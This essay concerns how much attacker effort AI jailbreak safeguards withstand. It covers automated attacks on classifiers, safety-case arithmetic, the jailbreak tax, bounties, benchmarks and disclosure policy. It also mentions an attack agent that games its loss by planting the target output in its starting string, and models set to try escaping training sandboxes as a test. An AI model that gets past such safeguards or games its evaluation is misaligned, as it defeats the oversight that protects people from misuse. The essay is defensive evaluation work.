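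Suppose the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries. Under the email filter's account rules (20 flags per account, $5 per new account), the attacker would need 16,500 accounts for $82,500, which is 250 times the cost of the queries. The attacker would also have to open them without anyone noticing that they were sending similar material. With these invented but plausible numbers, the bans protect the system far more than the price of queries does.

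An attack could cost less than $82,500, because AISI had no reason to avoid flags and may have triggered many more than necessary. An attacker who expects bans would design a method that triggers fewer flags, or do most of the search on a surrogate. Nobody can calculate the cost of such an attack from one that ignored bans, so the developer has to test the classifiers, monitoring and account rules together, against attackers who know about all three.

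Attackers were exempt from bans in the public challenge as well as in the automated test. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the challenge and did not use the cross-query monitoring that it says would help in practice. Both tests therefore measured the classifier alone and probably understated how well the full system would resist attack. A developer can't fairly cite the hours from one test as its product's strength and dismiss the other test because the product has further defenses.

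Another reply is that, according to a note in AISI's announcement, Constitutional Classifiers are designed to resist less skilled people with smaller query budgets and less time. A team that can spend months on research is outside that aim. This limit is sensible, and a developer can include it in a budget claim by stating the skill, queries and time that the claim covers. But the limit holds only until someone releases a working attack program, after which a less skilled person faces only the query cost and the bans. AISI has withheld its code, which protects the limit for now, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures against this particular attack.

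### "Thousands of hours" for Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the US government, AISI, private organizations and its own staff had attacked the model's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. These testers were probably more skilled on average than the participants in the first bounty, so their failure is stronger evidence that the safeguards are robust.

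Shortly after the launch, a hacker challenged the claim by announcing a jailbreak, but Anthropic denied that it was a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Within days, Anthropic had to shut the model down under a US export-control directive (Quartz, 2026). The model returned with new guardrails, so the hours of testing before launch no longer described exactly the product on sale. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

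The argument with the hacker was partly about definitions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks, including a standard definition of "universal". Until they agree on that definition, two companies can both report no universal jailbreaks after 1,000 hours and mean different things.

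Anthropic has published an early draft of a rating scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores each jailbreak on four factors and adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4:

- How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- How many kinds of attack it works for.
- How much effort and skill it takes to use once the attacker has the method.
- How easily an attacker can get the method in the first place.

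The last two factors separate the effort of using a method from the effort of finding it, much as smartcard evaluators do. A published method gets the full score for ease of discovery, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. But a method also gets zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. A jailbreak that someone found in an afternoon could therefore get the same score as one that took months, even though the next attacker may also need only an afternoon. Anthropic can raise the final level when the formula understates the risk, but recording the hours spent finding a method separately from whether it is secret would be better.

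The rating also depends on the date. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw before any other tool did would have been severe then, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Developers could publish details of such testing in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and a June 2026 card from Anthropic has sections on external red-teaming and a live bug bounty for prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, so anyone giving a figure for testers' effort would have to specify which level the testers attacked.

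Phrases such as "targeted red-teaming" or "thousands of hours in total" omit quantities that a reader needs to judge them. Three thousand hours could mean 300 people who each spent ten hours, or two people who each spent most of a working year. The first would be good evidence about casual attackers. The second would be better evidence about a serious research effort, although two attempts are too few to put a useful limit on such an effort's chance of success. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know the number of separate attempts and the length of the longest. The reader also needs to know what tools the testers had, which version of the safeguards they attacked, and whether the developer enforced its bans.

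## Using a budget claim in a safety case

A developer can use a safety case to connect hours of failed attacks, which do not themselves measure harm, to the amount of harm its safeguards prevent. A safety case starts from a broad claim about risk and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a test, a procedure or an expert's judgment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) does this for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less expected harm than a stated limit.

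The safety case covers novices, meaning people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, who must work for at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant adds no serious risk in other ways, such as by helping experts.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

The developer pays red teamers to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, which experts have chosen to represent the steps of a real attempt. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer does not enforce them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to a red teamer's total whenever it would have banned the account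 under its rules. Testers could have scored AISI's automated attack, which used accounts exempt from bans, in the same way.

Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from one success. The distribution f describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R once for a world without its assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that releasing the assistant adds.

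The safeguards change p by using up the attacker's time. Suppose an attacker can make Q useful requests per month to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes extra time E(r). Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

If evading the safeguards takes two months, an attacker with the safeguarded assistant is as likely to succeed after five months as one with an unprotected assistant is after three.

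The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Twenty people a year make an attempt, and each success does $100 million of damage. The chance of success grows by 0.1 percentage points per month of work without the assistant and by 1 percentage point per month with an unprotected assistant. Each attacker needs two months to get past the safeguards, after which the assistant answers everything. Attackers who would do better without the assistant ignore it.

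| Attackers | Time each spends | Chance without the assistant | Chance with it unprotected | Chance with it safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 month | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 3 months | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.6% | 6% | 4% |
| Expected harm per year | | $4.2 million | $42 million | $15.2 million |

The uplift is $37.8 million a year without safeguards and $11 million with them. If the developer's limit is $15 million, it can release the safeguarded assistant. All of the remaining uplift comes from the eight most persistent attackers, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of how many such people exist, which is probably the hardest to check. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

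### How small d has to be

Nobody knows in advance that evasion takes two months. What a budget claim provides is a limit, d, on the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards within the tested budget. It does not say when in that period a success might come, or how long the safeguards would last afterward. A cautious developer can assume the worst on both points: a share d of attackers gets past immediately, and everyone else succeeds as soon as the tested budget runs out. With a tested budget of two months, the uplift in millions of dollars is then at most

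37.8 · d + 11 · (1 − d)

The next table combines this formula with the 95% limits on d for research attempts that all fail.

| Failed two-month attempts | Upper limit on d | Upper limit on uplift per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | $21.5 million |
| 10 | 26% | $18.0 million |
| 20 | 14% | $14.8 million |
| 59 | 5% | $12.3 million |

The developer needs about 20 failed attempts to bring the limit below $15 million, and the next 39 would lower it by only $2.5 million. A d below about 15% is enough in this example, so the developer does not need to reach 5%, but a more dangerous assistant would need a much smaller d.

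Longer attempts are a better use of the money here. If the safeguards hold for three months, the six attackers who stop after three months gain nothing from the assistant, and the uplift at d = 0 falls from $11 million to $4.8 million. Ten failed attempts of three months each limit the uplift to $13.4 million. This takes 30 months of work instead of 40 and gives a lower limit. But all ten attempts must fail, which is less likely over three months than over two.

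### Are the red teamers as able as the attackers?

Clymer and colleagues require red teamers who are on average more competent than individual novices and have at least the same resources. The developer in their safety case hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success, gives them no shares in the company and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Red teamers may start with the easiest requests and learn the score of every answer they submit. A real attacker has to follow the steps of a plan and may waste weeks on a wrong answer, so these rules make the test harder on the safeguards than a real attack would be.

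The comparison with novices depends on the tools, though. A novice can afford an attack agent that costs a few hundred dollars to run, and may do better with it than an expert working by hand. The red team therefore needs every agent that a novice could get, and the safety case needs updating when better agents appear.

Patching is another weak point. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on jailbreaks found through its classifiers, the internet and a bounty program, so an attacker may get only a few answers before a jailbreak stops working. But this assumes that the developer notices the jailbreak, and an attacker who evades the classifiers and tells nobody can keep using it.

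### When one attacker shares a jailbreak

In the calculation so far, every attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards. Eight of the 20 attackers in the example spend at least three months trying. Even if each has a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak within the tested budget, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them does. If each has a 26% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. Hobbyists and researchers also look for jailbreaks, and many of them publish what they find. Once a universal jailbreak is public, attackers can evade the safeguards immediately, and the uplift rises toward $37.8 million.

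No realistic amount of testing before release removes this risk, so Clymer and colleagues rely on what the developer does after release. The red team keeps working and watches social media and black markets. The developer buys jailbreaks when their price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

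To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working completely. The harm rises gradually, because attackers still need time to finish their attempts, and in their example it crosses the limit after three months. This time depends heavily on how close to the limit the developer started. Suppose the uplift in the invented example climbs evenly to $37.8 million over six months. If it starts at $13.4 million, it passes the $15 million limit after 12 days. If it starts at $14.8 million, it does so after two days, so a developer that tests just enough to get under its limit has almost no time to react.

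Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not work well for harms that an attacker can cause with only a few answers or within days.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

Many jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher or bury it in a long role-play. The model has to handle the disguise as well as the question, and the resulting loss of ability is known as the jailbreak tax. A developer might hope that this tax leaves a jailbroken model too confused to be of much use. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best, as an attacker would.

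Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as it could. Much of the difference comes from the ciphers, since the stronger models can decode some that Haiku can't.

Suppose the developer in the example assumes that attackers' chance of success with the assistant falls in proportion to the model's accuracy. With two months of evasion, the uplift would be $6.4 million using Haiku's accuracy loss and $9.9 million using Opus's. A developer that measured the accuracy loss on a small model and applied it to a large one would underestimate the harm by about a third.

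Even a 7.7% loss of accuracy is probably an overestimate, because it averages over 28 jailbreaks and an attacker needs only the best one. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated attack. Zhu and colleagues used this attack on the three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers, and 92–100% of a small set of harmful prompts got through. Prefixes that evaded the classifier better did not reduce accuracy further, so a developer can't assume that stronger evasion will make the answers worse.

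The tax persists in some settings. It was larger on questions that need reasoning than on factual recall, and in a preliminary test on a multi-step agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average across several jailbreaks. All the models came from one company, and its current classifiers block most of the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise against relying on the tax in a safety case unless the developer has measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The cautious default is to set it to zero, as the invented example does.

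### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker who can't break one assistant can try another. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers could do this because the cost of a jailbreak differs so much between companies. With an open-weight model, they may not need a jailbreak. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

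Uplift measures only the harm that one developer adds, so it can be low even when total expected harm is high. Suppose a freely available model raises the chance of success without the assistant from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points per month. Expected harm without the assistant then rises sevenfold, to $29.4 million a year. No attacker in the example would do better by spending two months on the safeguarded assistant, so its uplift is zero and the developer passes its own test. If every company uses its competitors' weakly safeguarded models as the baseline, each can justify weak safeguards. A safety case should therefore report the expected harm with and without the assistant, as well as the difference.

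The stronger model may still be worth attacking. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks. An attacker could also send the innocent-looking parts of a project to the protected model and the rest to the open one. The uplift formula leaves out this strategy because it assumes that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unprotected assistant.

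### Why the claim needs an expiry date

A budget in dollars buys more research every year as agents get cheaper and better. If the price of a given amount of research halves every h months, and an attack is worth V to the attacker, a tested budget B stops exceeding V in real terms after

h · log₂(B/V) months

The test of the email filter cost $26,500 per attempt, and a break was worth about $4,900 to someone attacking one company. That margin lasts 29 months if prices halve every year, or 15 months if they halve every six months. These estimates assume that human work gets cheaper at the same rate, which is reasonable only if agents can replace it.

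Progress also comes in jumps, and a new agent may find a method that its predecessor would not have found on any budget. The expiry date should therefore depend on when attackers get such agents. On its page *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The page also reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each before users had received the fixes.

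A developer can use this delay by testing with a model it has not yet released. If that model comes out three months after the test, and open-weight models catch up with it six to seven months later, the results approximate what attackers could do with downloadable models nine or ten months after the test. OpenAI already does something similar for a different purpose, having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems where it trains new ones, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary of a document that OpenAI published in November.

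The estimate is a weak basis for a precise date. It concerns cybersecurity tasks, and the gap may be smaller in attack research, where the open-weight Kimi K2.6 kept up with Opus 4.6 in *Claudini*. Estimates also vary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI finds an average of four months on a general index of ability. Some attackers will not have to wait at all, because they will get a closed model to help on the day of its release. A cautious developer would assume a delay of four months for attackers who depend on open-weight models and no delay for those who can misuse a closed one.

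Some events should trigger a new test before the date arrives:

- The developer changes the model, its safeguards or its account rules, or connects the model to new tools.
- Someone publishes a new type of attack, or breaks another product that uses the same safeguards.
- The design of the safeguards or the weights of a classifier leak.
- A newly released agent breaks the positive control for much less than the test's agents needed.
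- Monitoring finds a working jailbreak in use, or on sale for less than the tested budget.
- The assistant becomes more capable, so that a successful attack does more damage.

The developer only has to run each new agent against the control to check for the fourth event. Safeguards undergo small changes so often that repeating the whole test each time would be impractical. The developer could instead repeat one or two attempts after a minor patch and keep the full set for a new design.

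### What developers commit to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity.

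OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes how the company protects models from training to public release. Each model and its safeguards need a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before a public release, OpenAI rechecks the robustness of its most advanced models with an internal system that runs automated attacks, and outside testers examine the most capable ones. After release, AI agents and people search for misuse across accounts. The account in 日本時事新聞 gives exact figures for other controls, such as 35 seconds to stop a research model's output, but none for the hours, queries or money the attackers spend.

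OpenAI also wants structured safety documents for large training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The paper's guidelines cover the dangers of training a model, not misuse by customers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and will revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations raise the risk. Further training and new integrations are both triggers in the list, and six months is close to Epoch's estimate of the open-weight delay.

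In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which it designed for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required it to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. The limit to realistic resources is close to an attacker budget, but it does not specify an amount.

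Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, both meant to show that the risk is "tolerably low". In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once the model has that ability, the developer needs the second kind, which is based on safeguards against misuse.

None of these standards specifies how much attacker effort the safeguards must withstand. A developer could call a risk "sufficiently minimized" after 50 hours of testing or after 5,000. One reason to leave the amount out of a general policy is that the right budget depends on the model and the threat, but that reason does not apply to the safety case for a particular model.

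### A model claim

For the assistant in the invented example, such a claim might read:

> Between September and November 2026, ten experts independently attacked version 4.2 of the assistant, with its safeguards and account rules in place. Each had three months, a full description of the safeguards, and $12,000 for agents, compute and accounts. They could use two AI agents, our strongest model (released on December 1) and the best open-weight model. None found a jailbreak that worked on more than 10 of 100 unseen requests. Two other experts with the same budget broke our previous safeguards. With 95% confidence, a similar attempt has at most a 26% chance of success. On the assumptions below, the assistant adds at most $13.4 million a year in expected harm, below the limit of $15 million.

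At $100 an hour, the ten attempts would cost about $600,000. The claim depends on these assumptions:

- Attackers are no more numerous, persistent or skilled than the experts estimated, and a success does no more than $100 million of damage.
- A jailbreak that works on 10 or fewer of the 100 requests gives an attacker no useful help. One that works on more makes the assistant as useful as an unprotected one.
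- Attackers find their own jailbreaks. If one becomes public, the developer notices and restricts access within a week, well before the 12 days in which the added harm would pass the limit.
- A separate argument covers well-funded groups, and harm that needs only a few answers.

The claim expires on April 1, 2027 (four months after the model's release), or as soon as one of the listed events occurs. The developer then has to repeat the test or restrict the dangerous uses until it has done so.

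## What reviewers, outside testers and regulators could require

The developer in the invented safety case chose to publish its attack budget. A developer with a worse result could leave the budget out, as could anyone writing a defense paper. Reviewers, outside testers and governments could make this omission harder, and they have several concrete proposals to work from.

### Checklists and working code

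Since 2019, reviewers have had a checklist by Carlini and colleagues for evaluating defenses against adversarial examples. Each of its 25 main items would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that turned out to be wrong. Under the checklist, authors should state a precise threat model, attack the complete defense, check that stronger attacks succeed more often, and report the settings of every attack. As a positive control, authors who invent an attack should also run it on defenses that others have already broken, or on a model they have weakened on purpose.

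The list has no item on how much work the authors put into their attacks. Carlini and colleagues also knew people might misuse the list. They thought some useless defenses would probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest, such as adversarial training, did not. Their first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

Reviewers could add a checklist item for the research budget. Authors can easily exaggerate their total hours, but a dated log is harder to fake. Tramèr and colleagues come close to providing one by describing their attacks on thirteen defenses in the order they tried things, without tidying the account afterwards. Authors who use AI agents can publish the agents' logs.

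The checklist also requires authors to release their code and trained models, which can save outside testers much of their time. The researchers who re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. At that rate, an outsider with 60 hours has only 10 left for the attack. Working code frees the other 50, giving the outsider six times as long to attack, and sharing it takes the authors little work.

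Nasr and colleagues want authors to go further and give people an easy way to interact with the defended model, because people were still better attackers than machines when they wrote in 2025. They also advise authors to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

An author can game this requirement by releasing code that nobody can run. Carlini and colleagues sensibly propose requiring installation instructions, the exact model from the evaluation, and a script that runs the whole defense with one command. A reviewer can often check these in minutes. It is harder to ensure that anyone attacks the defense, because outsiders are unpaid and have no obligation to try. The claim that no one has broken a defense since its code was released is weak evidence of robustness if no one has tried.

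### Automated attack research as the minimum

*Claudini* proposes automated attack research as a minimum test for any new defense. A defense that fails it is not credibly robust. The test does not depend on volunteers, costs about $700 per research run by the earlier estimate, and uses an agent with no stake in the defense's success.

Reviewers learn something definite if the agent breaks a defense, but much less if it fails. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, an automated search broke 69% of the scenarios that people broke. Suppose a conference receives 100 defenses, and a determined group of people could break 90 of them. The table shows the defenses left unbroken after the agent has attacked all 100.

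| Share of the 90 weak defenses that the agent breaks | Defenses that pass | Share of these that are strong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 53% |
| 70% | 37 | 27% |
| 30% | 73 | 14% |

If the test catches 70% of weak defenses, it removes 63 of them, which would help reviewers a lot. But nearly three-quarters of the defenses that pass are still weak, so authors shouldn't present a pass as strong evidence of robustness.

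The agent's success rate would probably fall once authors knew which agent to expect, because they could run it themselves beforehand and adjust the defense until it survived. Some of this would be useful, since it would repair real weaknesses. But Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defense with the same attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness, and Nasr and colleagues say that authors should not treat automated attacks as a target. Passing would be even easier if authors could choose the agent, since *Claudini* found large differences between agents and almost any defense would survive a weak one.

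Someone also has to check what the agent is doing. In *Claudini*'s experiment with random tokens, GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could make the task much easier by putting the desired output into the starting string. This trick had the lowest loss in the comparison of agents, 0.04 on new targets, but did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the best old method after tuning. A reviewer who looked only at the loss would have overrated both the attack and any defense that withstood it.

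Small groups can probably afford one run, but a single failed run proves little. Twenty runs would cost about $14,000, plus the time of someone who can tell a real attack from a trick. A group that builds a filter around a closed model would also need a black-box attacker.

### Who would run the attacks

A shared attack service could solve several of these problems. A conference or nonprofit would run the same agent, with the same library and budget, on every defense and on a positive control. Three runs on each of 200 papers at $687 a run would cost about $412,000, excluding staff. If the agent has a 60% chance of breaking a defense on each run, three runs would break it at least once 94% of the time. Three runs are far too few to support a small d, so the service could screen out weak defenses but couldn't replace a budget claim.

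Funding the service through sponsors would be better than charging authors, because a fee of $2,000 per paper would exclude the small groups it is meant to help. The service could limit tuning by allowing one official test per paper and keeping a second agent private.

The service would have to use the same version of the agent for perhaps a year, or results from March and October would not be comparable. An open-weight agent would be best, since no company could change or withdraw it partway through the year. When the service adopted a new version, it could retest some of the old defenses to show how much harder the test had become. By December, real attackers might have agents almost a year newer than the official one, so a pass should always be reported with its date, as in "survived the 2027 test".

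Bounties attract human attackers, who may find attacks that an AI agent misses. In October 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched a prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Under the rules, a person must drive each AI agent, so the contest tests people working with agents rather than fully automated research. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. Researchers offering bounties on academic defenses would be competing with well-funded companies for these people.

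The size of the prize also limits what an unclaimed bounty can show. An expert whose time is worth $100 an hour and who expects to need 200 hours will not work for a $10,000 prize, even if success is certain. If five equally good teams compete for a single prize, each has at most a one-in-five chance of winning, so the prize would have to exceed $100,000 to justify 200 hours of work by each team. A sponsor who offers less can't cite the lack of winners as evidence that the defense withstands 200 hours of work.

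### A floor for commercial products

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a minimum for the robustness of companies' models. Timm and colleagues consider a minimum much easier to define than how robust a model should be, which requires detailed modeling of the risks. Under the standard, a developer should use defenses that several competitors already have in production, and these should stop attacks that are easy to find. A model fails if any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types the standard lists reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or weapons that could kill many people.

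The standard puts pressure on developers because they cannot claim it is impossible to meet. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model, and it runs the tests itself, so a company cannot choose a weak attacker. Repeating the same test can also show where a product has changed. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose.

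A developer could still improve its score without making its system much safer in general. FAR.AI gives developers an unredacted report before publication so that they can fix the weaknesses, and they also learn from it what to expect in the next test. Memorizing the prompts wouldn't be enough, because FAR.AI can draw new combinations of techniques, but a developer could train a filter on those techniques.

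Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in July 2026, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that by early August somebody had used one to get the model's help with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues intend to add adaptive attacks to a later version of the standard.

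MLCommons, whose members come from universities and industry, measures resistance to jailbreaks differently. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes version 0.5 of a benchmark in which testers score a model's safety on ordinary prompts, apply a standard set of jailbreaks, and score it again with the same automated judge. The drop in score, called the "Resilience Gap", averaged 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images.

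The gap between a model's safety scores on ordinary prompts and under attack is a poor target for developers. If one model's score falls from 95% to 75% under attack, and another's falls from 60% to 55%, the second has a much smaller gap but gives more unsafe answers in both tests. A developer could shrink the gap by making the model less safe on ordinary prompts. Buyers should look at the score under attack first. MLCommons wants companies to use the results in formal risk management, and it keeps the test data, settings and logs for auditors. These records would be just as useful in a test that measures robustness relative to the attacker's research budget.

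### Why a comparable test gets easier to beat

Both product tests use fixed attacks because buyers want to compare models. When two models face the same prompts, the testers' skill cannot explain a difference in their scores. But the longer the prompts stay the same, the more developers can prepare for them. An attacker who adapts to each model avoids this problem, but then the models face different attacks, and one may do better only because its attacker happened to perform poorly.

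Testers could hold the attackers' budget constant instead of the attacks. Each product would face the same kinds of agents and experts, with the same starting library, time and money, and the attackers could try anything they liked. This comparison would be fair but expensive, because a few attempts give an imprecise result. Suppose attackers break one product in three of ten attempts and another in six of ten. If the two were equally robust, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time. A fixed benchmark can be much more precise, since running thousands of prompts is cheap, but it measures robustness only to those prompts.

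A reasonable compromise is to start with a fixed test, which takes little effort, and spend the attack budget only on products that pass. FAR.AI's test already showed that Grok 4.5's safeguards are weak, so confirming it doesn't require 200 expert hours. The developer should publish the two results separately, because averaging them would obscure how quickly a new attack broke a defense that scored well against old ones.

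### What outside testers can reach and publish

To run a budget test on a product, an outside team needs a version that will not change for several weeks, a description of the safeguards, permission to send harmful requests, and an agreement about whether the developer will enforce its bans.

Few people who find jailbreaks work on terms like these. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, point out that looking for harmful outputs breaks the companies' usage policies, and that legal protection for security research may not cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting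 security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Such agreements can distort the evidence for a budget claim. Suppose outsiders make 20 attempts to break a product, and ten succeed. If the developer can keep the successes secret, readers see ten failures in ten attempts. They would calculate that an attempt has at most a 26% chance of success, although half of the attempts succeeded. Outside testers should therefore insist on the right to publish how many attempts they started, how much they spent on each and how each ended. The developer can reasonably ask them to withhold the attack itself until it has fixed the weakness.

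Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by rules the finder cannot see, so a company that hopes to announce "no universal jailbreaks" decides what counts as one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. They praise Anthropic's newer program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which is open to anyone and requires no nondisclosure agreement. Finders may warn other companies, and they may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing, so a finder who spends 200 hours at $100 an hour gives away $20,000 of work. The program will probably attract reports of cheap attacks more than expensive ones.

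As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, warn every affected company at once, and give them a limited time to repair their models. Afterwards it would pay the finder from a fund the companies supply and publish how often jailbreaks appear, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Repair times would help developers estimate how often an attacker could use a method before it stopped working. If the clearinghouse also recorded the hours and money spent on each discovery, developers could check their budget claims against real attacks.

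Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he stands to gain from more outside testing. His proposal also has risks. A store of unrepaired jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and companies that fund the clearinghouse might press it to grade leniently. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities made a start in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT center. Its usefulness depends on whether the AI companies respond.

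### Audits without an attack budget

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. It is voluntary and includes independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

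- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

None of these commitments specifies an amount of attacker effort or a deadline for the auditors. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, so it could write standards that it already meets. If a standard only requires the company to "test its safeguards against jailbreaks", an auditor would have to approve the test whether it lasted ten hours or a thousand.

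The January standards could easily include the attacker's budget. Each company would state what its attackers could see and spend, how many attempts they started, how many succeeded, whether they broke the positive control and when the result expires. An auditor could check all of this against logs and invoices without knowing how to write a jailbreak. Security regulators already know the idea from Common Criteria certificates, which state how strong an attacker a product should resist.

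A government that wanted to set a minimum attack budget would have to choose carefully between tokens and dollars. Suppose a rule requires safeguards to withstand 2 billion tokens of agent work, and the price of that work halves every year. After three years, an attacker could do the same work for an eighth of the money, and the rule would be much too weak. A minimum of $25,000, spent at the prices of the day, would tighten automatically because the same sum would then buy eight times as much agent work. That figure would still be wrong for many products, since breaking an email assistant's safeguards is worth far less to an attacker than getting help with a weapon. Requiring every developer to publish the attack budget it uses and justify the amount would avoid setting one figure for all products.

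Developers have a legal reason to resist these requirements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. The log of a serious attack is such a record, especially if the attackers came close to succeeding. If publishing a budget remains voluntary, the company that tests hardest may create the most evidence against itself. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the log from every developer, or by limiting the log's use in court when the developer promptly fixed the weaknesses it revealed.
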